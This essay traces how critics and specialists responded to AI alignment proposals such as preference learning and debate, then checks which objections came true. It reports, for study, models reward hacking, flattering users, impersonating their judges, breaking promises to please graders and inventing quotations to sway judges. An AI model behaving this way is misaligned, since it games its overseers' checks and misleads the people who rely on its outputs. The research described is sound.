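Even with good labels, optimizing too far against the reward model made the summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early version of the reward model, varying the strength of the penalty, β, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the researchers weakened it, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

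In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a 28-year-old man had asked Reddit whether he was too old to start gymnastics. The over-trained model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a crude, unrelated demand for a change of policy.

This was reward hacking against a learned score. The reward model was trained on a fairly narrow range of summaries, so its scores for summaries this strange were unreliable. ROUGE, an older standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, stopped being useful sooner when the researchers optimised for it, and the best summaries it produced were considerably worse.

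Even the final reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63 percent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 percent of the time.

### A short thread on Hacker News

The Hacker News thread about the 2019 announcement has only a handful of comments. One reader thought the sign error showed how easily an AI can "go evil" if nobody is worrying about safety, and pointed out that the only people authorised to stop the run were asleep.

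The second half of that comment is fairer than the first. Several of the researchers, including Christiano, Amodei and Irving, had worked on AI safety for years, and their stated purpose was to bring safety techniques closer to real conversation. Their mistake is better described as leaving an experiment unattended with no alarm than as neglecting safety.

Another commenter told OpenAI to release the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 instead of "just talking about it" for media exposure, though OpenAI had already released it in August. The complaint still had some basis, because the code that accompanied the paper worked only with the smallest GPT-2. Anyone repeating the main experiments would have had to adapt the code.

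Others wanted something they could use. One asked whether an ordinary person could fine-tune the 774-million-parameter model yet. Another suggested a paid service for hobbyists, with a simple web form that would show two snippets of text and train the model on the user's choice. Scale's founder said that the company had supplied the human preferences and was excited about the work.

The most perceptive comment came from the developer of an open-source writing tool, who could easily have recorded which suggestions users picked and trained on those choices, but felt uneasy about doing so without users' knowledge and was nervous about European privacy law. The choices themselves were also a problem, because people sometimes pick the funniest option even when it isn't the best. For example, when the developer showed the tool on Reddit, the most upvoted response was a story about a *Game of Thrones*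 character and a brothel.

No comment in the thread mentions the copied summaries, but this developer had run into the same difficulty. A click records that somebody chose a text but not why. They might have chosen it for its quality, because it amused them, or because they wanted to finish work early.

Interest in the sign error outlasted the thread. Writer (2024) retold the story in a video, *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, in which an OpenAI researcher "made a typo - and birthed an evil AI". Ziegler and colleagues' own account is less dramatic, with someone introducing the bug while reorganising code.

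### What specialists praised

Specialists paid more attention to the rest of the work. In October 2019 the Alignment Newsletter reported the mixed results, the need for clearer labelling tasks and the sign error. Its contributor Sudhanshu was glad to see researchers discuss failures in a mainstream language task. Rohin Shah, the newsletter's editor, particularly liked that people had evaluated the results, because he thought this was much more robust than any automated measure.

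The copied summaries fit that view poorly, because people had evaluated those too and overwhelmingly approved of them. Human evaluation is only as robust as the procedures that make people evaluate carefully. Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to have the same labellers train a model and then grade it, since training rewards the model for exploiting their habits.

A year later, Shah himself drew a similar lesson in the Alignment Newsletter issue *How to make explanations of neurons compositional*, which was named after a different paper. He wrote that the 2020 work showed how important data quality becomes at scale. He also concluded that developers cannot optimise a learned reward as far as they like, even with a very large model.

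### Were these two ideas or one?

The most detailed criticism came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who ran a text-generating bot with its own model of readers' preferences. In *On learning to summarize* (2020), nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI had joined two almost unrelated ideas: training a model to predict people's preferences from data collected from them, and using reinforcement learning to make a language model maximise a score for a whole text. In the blogger's view, the score could come from any source, and the preferences could be useful without reinforcement learning.

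The 2020 paper supports the claim that learning from preferences can be separated from reinforcement learning. For one comparison, Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This method uses people's preferences but no reinforcement learning.

nostalgebraist doubted that the second part was worth its cost, and wrote, "As always, you never want to be doing RL." GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3 had become good writers by learning to predict one word at a time. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", the mistake is in the last word, and a person could mark that word directly. OpenAI's method turned the complaint into a score for the whole text, then left reinforcement learning to find the word again.

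This argument is strong for false statements but weaker for omissions, because a summary that leaves out the main point may contain no wrong words to mark. Stiennon and colleagues also reported that training on comparisons helped most with covering the important information.

Nostalgebraist also objected that the people who supplied the preferences seemed to have judged the final summaries. A model trained on someone's taste will suit that person better than one trained on Reddit posts. The high agreement between labellers and researchers partly answers this, since it suggests that the labellers' preferences were not peculiar to them. But Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried spending the same money on good human-written summaries and training a model to imitate those. Without that test, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from using comparisons rather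 than from hiring careful, well-paid people.

nostalgebraist also noticed an apparent contradiction with 2017, when agents trained on comparisons collected entirely in advance had behaved bizarrely, as in the endless Pong rallies. By 2020, OpenAI was keeping the reward model fixed while each language model trained. In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested that the drift penalty, which the 2017 method lacked, was enough to explain the difference. nostalgebraist agreed that the explanation made sense, having realised that the rude summaries produced under a weak penalty were bizarre behaviour of just the same sort.

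### Gwern's music

Gwern, an independent writer known for experiments with GPT-2, had tried the 2019 method on poetry and music, and found the reinforcement learning frustrating and unstable. In the discussion of nostalgebraist's post, a commenter who was evidently Gwern described weakening the penalty so that the music model, which wrote tunes as text, would find pieces that scored well but sounded bad. Gwern would label these as bad so that the reward model could learn from its mistakes, but the music model kept finding slightly different versions of the same trick.

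Gwern did not think poor labelling was the cause, reasoning that no one could rate music to Gwern's taste better than Gwern. It seemed more likely that a small reward model needs too many examples to learn a subtle preference, and that the larger models of 2020 needed fewer. Others in the discussion gave more of the credit to better labels.

Stiennon and colleagues' measurements give Gwern some support. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. But the researchers improved the labelling and enlarged the models in the same project, and did not test how worse labels would affect a large model.

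### One article in the press

Three searches for press coverage found one article about the 2020 paper and none about the 2019 paper. So few searches can't rule out other articles, but they would probably have found coverage on the scale of GPT-2's.

*Human Feedback Improves OpenAI Model Summarizations* (2020), an article on the AI news site Synced, explained the reward model correctly, quoted OpenAI on the importance of aligning more powerful models, and warned that beating the Reddit summaries did not mean human-level performance. It wrongly gave BERT, a Google model of a different design, as an example of the models involved.

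Synced left out the over-trained models and their rude summaries, so its readers learned that optimising the reward model improved results, but not that too much optimisation made them worse. Reporters had similarly omitted the gripper and the Pong rallies in 2017. This time OpenAI had included the failure in its announcement, next to the gymnast's original question.

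## Which objections came back from one proposal to the next?

Doubts about human judges followed preference learning, debate and recursive reward modelling, and every group of readers raised them somewhere. Most of the other objections belonged to one or two proposals. The table marks an objection only where somebody put it in writing, and the letters show who did:

- R: reporters, or a writer whom a reporter quoted
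- D: developers and other users of general forums
- M: machine-learning researchers and other computer scientists
- A: alignment specialists and contributors to their forums
- own: the people who made the proposal

| Objection | Safe interruptibility | *Concrete Problems* | Preference learning | Debate | Amplification, recursive reward modelling | GPT-2 | The field, or OpenAI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
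| The danger is science fiction or far off | D | | | | | | R, D, M |
| The tests are toys | | | own | A | own | | |
| Human judges are unreliable | | | R, D, M, own | R, A, own | A | | |
| Persuasion is not truth | | | | R, A, own | | | |
| Whose values does it learn? | | | D | | own | | |
| This is ordinary engineering under a new name | D | D | M | | | D, M | M |
| The announcement is publicity | | | D | | | D, M | A |
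| Safety work speeds up capabilities | | | | | | | A |

An empty cell means only that no example turned up. The column for amplification and recursive reward modelling has few entries, partly because hardly anyone outside the specialist forums discussed these proposals.

The question of whose values a system learns hardly came up. The blogger nostalgebraist raised a version of it about OpenAI's summaries, and DeepMind set it aside in advance in its agenda. The last row, on speeding up AI, has no entry under any single proposal because critics objected to OpenAI's general research and its promise to share the results, not to a particular alignment method.

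### What an experiment can settle

Complaints about judges, persuasion and toy tests concern how a proposal works, so researchers can check them by running the method. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it counted how often labellers approved of copied summaries, and again when it had people debate physics puzzles with known answers.

Readers can check the objection that a proposal was old engineering under a new name by comparing papers, as the conference reviewers did in 2017. To judge whether a proposal was publicity, they have to look at the company's conduct, because that objection is about motives.

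The objection that dangerous AI is far off concerns the field's premise rather than its methods. Teaching a backflip with 900 human comparisons provides the same evidence about human feedback however far away superintelligence is. Many developers had encountered arguments about the premise before they heard of any of the methods.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In a February 2015 interview, which Jezebel carried as *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people may be dying of pollution in a Martian colony hundreds of years from now, but nobody can do productive work on that today. He also said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on something so distant. A LessWrong user posted his remarks under the title *Andrew Ng dismisses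 UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI").

Ng repeated the line at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he did not mind other people setting up committees to study killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it". In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, on the question-and-answer site Quora, he also argued that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled.

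The Mars comparison contains two claims. The first is that the danger is remote, which no alignment method could confirm or refute. The second is that nobody can usefully work on it yet. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) directly challenged the second claim three months after the conference by presenting five problems that researchers could study on existing systems. Unlike a population on Mars, agents that exploit a badly chosen score already existed, and OpenAI described one that December.

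### Cegłowski's six premises

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016 about what he called "The Idea That Eats Smart People". In the text on his site Idle Words, *Superintelligence* (2016), he rebuilt Bostrom's argument from six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so a machine could in principle do what it does.
3. Minds far more intelligent than ours are possible, just as a motorcycle is faster than a cheetah.
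4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever it wanted, it would want to improve itself.

Anyone who accepts all six premises should expect a program that reaches human level to redesign itself very quickly. Cegłowski illustrated this with a joke-telling robot that spends a weekend making itself funnier, then greets the researchers on Monday with a joke that makes them die laughing.

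He directed most of his objections at the last two premises. He said AI was succeeding because engineers poured huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which contain no part that a program could keep adjusting to become cleverer. He argued that children need years among other people to become intelligent, and that a machine that learned from people would have to learn at their pace. He also thought that much of what we call intelligence belongs to a civilisation, so Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a chip. He doubted that intelligence brings ambition, since the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

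One of his arguments was that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no chance of writing a moral code that survives thousands of rounds of self-modification. This matters only if the six premises are right, and in that case it helps the other side, because it is a reason to be more afraid.

The second half of Cegłowski's talk was about the people who believe in AI risk. He imagined strangers in robes coming to the door with an irrefutable case that a UFO is on its way, and thought it reasonable to send them away because of the robes. He saw similar warning signs in AI risk: a godlike being, the promise of immortality, an urgent need for money, and rich men who think they are Batman. Such signs may be a fair guide for someone with no time to check an argument, but they would look the same whether or not the argument was sound.

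In his October 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", Maciej Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". This was true of superintelligence, but not of the narrower worry that machines pursue the goals people write down instead of the ones they mean. The Google paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had turned that worry into test problems four months earlier, which the talk doesn't mention.

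Developers' media liked Cegłowski's talk. Torkington (2016) wrote in *Four short links*, a column for the technical publisher O'Reilly, "It's all my favorite part. Read it." On the same day, Boing Boing (2016) called the fear of superintelligence a "fundamentally evidence-free, fuzzy idea". Farrell (2016), in *Frankenstein's Children*, praised the talk as "really good on silly claims by philosophers about AI". He disputed only its verdict on science fiction. Cegłowski had called English-language science fiction terrible and recommended the Polish author Stanisław Lem as a cure.

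MIRI published a reply within three weeks of these recommendations. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017) separated arguments about whether the idea is correct from arguments about its wider implications, and ended with a discussion of how people conduct such debates.

Searches did not find the 2016 Hacker News discussion of the talk, but programmers discussed it again in the thread *Superintelligence*, posted by thoughtpeddler (2026). Many of the comments are about cheetahs and whether a person can outrun a horse. One user said they had often cited the talk when arguing against people who picture advanced AI as the God of the Bible. Another had heard that picture only from sceptics, and thought believers expected something more like a chess computer that could also do other kinds of thinking.

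Cegłowski opened with the physicists of 1945, who asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. The sharpest critic in the thread replied that for AI "we don't have those numbers", and that pointing to other problems is no substitute for them. Cegłowski had made the first half of this point himself. He said the physicists could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions well, and he compared present knowledge of the mind to alchemy. The commenter saw this ignorance as a reason to worry rather than, as Cegłowski did, a reason to doubt the scenario.

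Cegłowski wanted the focus to be on surveillance and the ways people use machine learning against one another. Some Slashdot users shared this priority. In a December 2017 thread, *Stephen Hawking I Fear AI May Replace Humans Altogether*, one commenter saw no replacement for humans "at any point we can envision yet" but expected unsettling consequences much sooner, because software could apply human judgement cheaply and without tiring. The commenter's first example was state surveillance.

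### Chollet against the intelligence explosion

François Chollet had more authority with machine-learning engineers because he had created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. In late 2017 he published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one, is impossible. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage for MIRI in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

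Chollet's first argument was that general intelligence doesn't exist. He held that an octopus's intelligence is specialized for being an octopus, and a human's for being human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method beats chance across all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin flips is equally likely, no rule for guessing the fourth flip after three heads will be right more than half the time.

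Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, and that a method can be general by being good at finding them. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, and on a fair coin its estimate soon settles close to a half, so it loses little there. It cannot detect that a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, which a person would spot at once. People are therefore more general than the rule, and a machine could be more general than people in the same sense. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* complained that Chollet's definition would make even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited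 computing power, "highly specialized" in being AIXI.

This reply refutes the objection based on the theorem, but Chollet's second argument is harder to dismiss. He argued that human intelligence lies mostly in books, tools and institutions, so civilisation as a whole would build superhuman AI over a long time, and no single AI would be able to build its own successor. Yudkowsky answered with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. He also pointed out that Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of chess players who chose their moves together online.

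Both examples are games with exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself as many times as needed. Nobody has an equally exact way to score AI research. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and more general problems, but he acknowledged that someone might produce a counterargument.

Chollet's third argument was that armies, investments and factories all feed on their own success, yet bottlenecks always appear and progress stays roughly linear. His main example was science. He had already argued in *The Singularity is not coming* in 2012 that scientific progress was linear even though the number of scientists was growing exponentially. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy. He added that limits do not make something harmless, since even a supernova has a finite temperature. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed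 bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hold back a single AI.

Programmers had known a version of this argument for years. In the Hacker News thread *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (billswift, 2010), a commenter guessed that each new AI would gain too little intelligence to keep up with the growing difficulty of designing the next one. A later blog post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, put numbers to the idea. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, a machine at level 1,000 improves only three times as fast as one at level 10, compared with a hundred times as fast under exponential growth. The post left open which pattern machine design follows and concluded only that an intelligence explosion was not certain.

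Computer scientists disagreed about Chollet's essay. Lemire (2017), in *Science and Technology links (December 1st, 2017)*, wrote that Chollet "convincingly tears apart this theory" and said he himself had made many of the same points a week before. The blogger aqsalose, who had found the essay through Twitter and Hacker News, reported in *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that knowledgeable acquaintances were not convinced.

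Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with parts of the essay but thought science was speeding up, because each discovery supplies tools for the next. He was "with the alarmists" about releasing technology whose behaviour nobody can predict. But he objected to discussing this risk in terms of intelligence and consciousness, which reminded him of people praying to the weather. He wrote that researchers should check that a system stays within set limits, "whether it is Windows 10 or an AI algorithm". Someone with this view can reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still want to know why a robot gripper fooled its evaluators.

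### Critics who thought OpenAI made things worse

People who accepted the premise had a different complaint. In December 2015, days after OpenAI's launch, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on Slate Star Codex. Altman had just told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be available to everyone, and that if many people had AIs, they would keep the occasional "Dr. Evil" in check.

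Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to worry about. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. He thought the best hope was for the ablest researchers to join Dr. Good and gain a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes what they learn, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

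Alexander stated the two assumptions that the argument depends on. The first is a hard takeoff, a jump from animal-level to superhuman AI that leaves no time to react. He thought this plausible because evolution took millions of years to produce hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to reach nuclear weapons. The second is that powerful AI is hard to control. Google can patch its maps when they send a driver towards a cliff, but a more capable system might resist the patch. He agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress turned out to be slow and control easy. Chollet attacked the first assumption in an essay two years later.

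Alexander was unsure of his conclusion. He hoped OpenAI's founders knew something he didn't, and suspected they were acting out of desperation in a race that had already begun. OpenAI moved some way towards the caution he had wanted when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

In April 2017 Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* extended the charge to OpenAI's existence. If OpenAI's research leads towards superintelligence, he argued, a second strong laboratory gives DeepMind a reason to rush, and open publication helps others join the race. If it doesn't, OpenAI draws money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI that work on the long-term problem. Hoffman thought the second case more likely. His evidence was that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of such groups, had just made the biggest grant in its history to OpenAI.

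Commenters' objections weakened the first case the most. One reader pointed out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had major laboratories before OpenAI existed, and Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind. Another, Andrew Schreiber, argued that DeepMind's victories at Go had done far more to start a race in Asia. He also expected China to distrust any call to slow down, because Ng had used the Mars comparison on Chinese state television to play down safety concerns.

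Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, replied at length in a personal capacity. He agreed that openness makes coordination somewhat harder, but thought the effect was small because computing hardware and skilled researchers would matter much more in future than access to the results of 2017. He also conceded that OpenAI was not investing much in alignment at the time and that a promise to publish everything could become a problem, and said he would have preferred OpenAI to explain its position differently.

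Hoffman answered that OpenAI's contradictory statements might amount to a bid for the "Good Guys AI" brand. He worried more that people would "work on the easier problem and call it the harder one". Two days earlier, another commenter, Sarah Constantin, had made a similar criticism of Christiano's whole approach. She expected safeguards for ordinary learning systems to fail on much stronger ones, and thought the real problem would require new fields of mathematics. She called the idea that "AI safety is basically like ML" (machine learning) dangerously seductive, because it let engineers believe they could save the world without leaving their careers.

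Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that human feedback could constrain a sufficiently strong learner and still leave it useful. He didn't think anyone had shown that such methods could contain people. Unlike Ng's and Chollet's objections, this one is about a mechanism, but nobody could test it in 2017 because no learner that strong existed. Christiano thought there was about an even chance that his approach could work. He wanted researchers to try the easy approaches thoroughly "before trying to rally the community behind a crazy hard approach". The backflip experiment, which he and his colleagues published two months later, did not resolve Mowshowitz's objection.

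## Which objections were borne out?

This section counts an objection as borne out if someone made it by the end of 2020, it named a particular failure, and researchers or users later saw that failure happen. General pessimism, such as gworley's 2018 conclusion that debate was unlikely to be useful for alignment, doesn't count because almost any disappointing result would be consistent with it. A developer's remark on Hacker News in 2019, that people sometimes choose the funniest text even when it isn't the best, was specific enough for later events to confirm or contradict.

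Forums produce so many comments that a few predictions will come true by luck, so the reasons behind a prediction matter as much as the prediction. Alignment researchers often warned that their own proposals could fail in the ways critics predicted, so outside critics who were right were not always first.

### Judges who reward what pleases them

OpenAI accidentally tested human feedback on a huge scale. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after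 the release started.

OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains ChatGPT, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company did not say how much each change contributed.

Users' approval then misled OpenAI a second time. Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's own tests mostly looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 that it was dangerous to let the same labellers train a model and then grade it. In 2025 OpenAI did something similar by using the approval of ChatGPT's users both to train the model and to evaluate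 it.

The Hacker News developer came closer than any other outsider to predicting this. Willison (2025), another developer, compared OpenAI's explanation of the fault in an AI's personality to a good postmortem of a service outage.

This kind of failure can also happen when the judge is a model. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells a story about an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive-sounding text and ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more carefully in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems while a weaker Gemini model judged its answers. They had the correct answers but did not use them in training.

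The model's rewards kept rising while its share of correct answers peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained them. The judge's assessments also shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Stiennon and colleagues had already found in 2020 that reward could rise while quality fell, so specialists knew of this failure, but the press and the forums had hardly mentioned it.

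Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes will score well. The two usually look identical, because graders mostly reward the intended behaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, separated them in four steps:

1. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.
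2. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For another version, they swapped the two preferences.
3. They gave each version a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the work.
4. They compared how often the versions broke the promise.

The early copy broke it 40 percent of the time after learning that the grader wanted the task finished, and 24 percent of the time after learning that the grader wanted honesty. The late copy broke it 87 and 9 percent of the time, respectively.

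These were unfinished models with beliefs the researchers had planted, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The experiment doesn't show how the released o3 behaved. It also doesn't quite match the early critics' predictions, because they worried about gullible people and this grader was automated. The July 2020 forum post about debate came closer. Its author imagined an AI that would use any available means to win the judge's verdict, although the example was world takeover rather than a broken promise.

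### Arguments with a hidden flaw

OpenAI's researchers found rules that made it harder for dishonest debaters to dodge questions as they had in the 2019 experiments. For example, a debater could question a saved copy of the opponent, which did not know what had happened later in the debate and so could not adjust its story. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find.

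They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Simple tests show that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater wants to show that it has no prime factors, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. It has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest side's proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since the honest player could explain why factoring is much harder than testing. But as far as they could tell, somebody could build a similar argument for every physics question they had been using.

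If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the error 98 percent of the time. When that happens, the judge can't tell the argument from an honest one of the same length. Irving and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2018 by assuming perfect debaters. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the AI may have a short route to its answer, while the version a person could check is too long for it to write out.

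Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier. A LessWrong commenter also came close to describing it in 2018, with an example in which a debater lies about a long calculation. That objection was borne out, because it described the mechanism and people later encountered that mechanism in real debates.

The objection in Christiano's prize contest about problems that people solve through sudden insight later gained support. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano wrote that experts can often be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to prove it to a layperson step by step. They thought this might limit amplification as well as debate.

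Theorists have since narrowed the problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe an AI, Alice, that defends a claim by arguing that most published papers support it. Suppose she says two-thirds do. If most papers don't in fact support it, the true share is at most half, so she has falsely counted at least one-sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, can pick one of her supporting papers at random and has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a lie.

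If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win by showing that one error would overturn her result. Otherwise he picks a paper, and Alice has to break her claim about it into smaller claims in the same way. With a 1/4 chance of success in each of three rounds, Bob finds the lie at least once in 64 attempts on average, so about 300 attempts would give him a 99 percent chance of finding it. With 99 smaller claims at each level, checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims.

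Another theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), found that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate even when the question is complex. But Li and colleagues' method works only for arguments that survive a few errors, so it can't establish an important truth that rests on a long, fragile chain of reasoning. They also proved that no other method that treats human judgements as a black box can do much better.

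### Where debate helped judges

The first large experiments with language models used science-fiction stories. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the arguments, with quotations that a program had checked against the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

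| How the judge answered | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 48% | 60% |
| With one adviser | 54% | 78% |
| With a debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges less accurate with a single adviser but more accurate with two debaters. The result is the best evidence so far for Irving and colleagues' 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when checked quotations can settle the matter.

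Most of the benefit of debate disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine kinds of question, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But it clearly beat having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, and even then the judge did better by reading the article. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* reported that debate "always led to more accuracy", which is true only of the comparison with a single adviser.

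Vaniver worried in 2018 that debate worked on toy examples because they were simplified. These results partly support that worry, since much of the gain came from artificially limiting what the judge could read.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offered an explanation for the mixed record. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models they tried. In those three, the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, which is a difficulty for a theory that relies on long exchanges to reach hard questions.

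All of these experiments tested models that were already trained, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. In 2026, Kenton's team used debate in training, adding a critic to the set-up in which the mathematics model had learned to impersonate its judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without, while a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. More importantly, accuracy with the critic held steady instead of falling.

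The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited its word count. When they weakened the judge, it invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis, even with the limit in place. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless somebody restricts them.

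Wei Dai and Irving disagreed about short debates in 2018, and both seem to have been partly right. Word limits did reduce manipulation, but the 2026 team reported that they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

In the most recent results, debate helped people but not weaker AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, then showed them a debate and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, so the debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but people were still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A single adviser did not improve accuracy.

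For AI judges, the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar AI judges discussed a question, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one did. This is a practical problem because AI judges are the ones developers can afford to use throughout training.

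*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) concludes that judging attempts at persuasion is too hard for a weak judge. It proposes that the AI systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check.

### Persuasion without an opponent

In 2018, Janelle Shane worried about AI debaters winning by playing on emotions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. These debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

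In another experiment, AI raised over three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

Shane was right that machines would become formidable persuaders but probably wrong about how they would do it. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed people's minds, and false claims were about as effective as true ones. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

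Irving and colleagues had worried about wishful thinking in judges. Hackenburg's listeners had a related weakness, since they could not tell which facts were false. But these conversations resemble the single adviser more than a debate, because nobody argued the other side. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later.

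### From backflips to ChatGPT

Reviewers called the 2017 preference-learning paper incremental, and reporters called human feedback too slow. Neither objection predicted the method's future well. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to also thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

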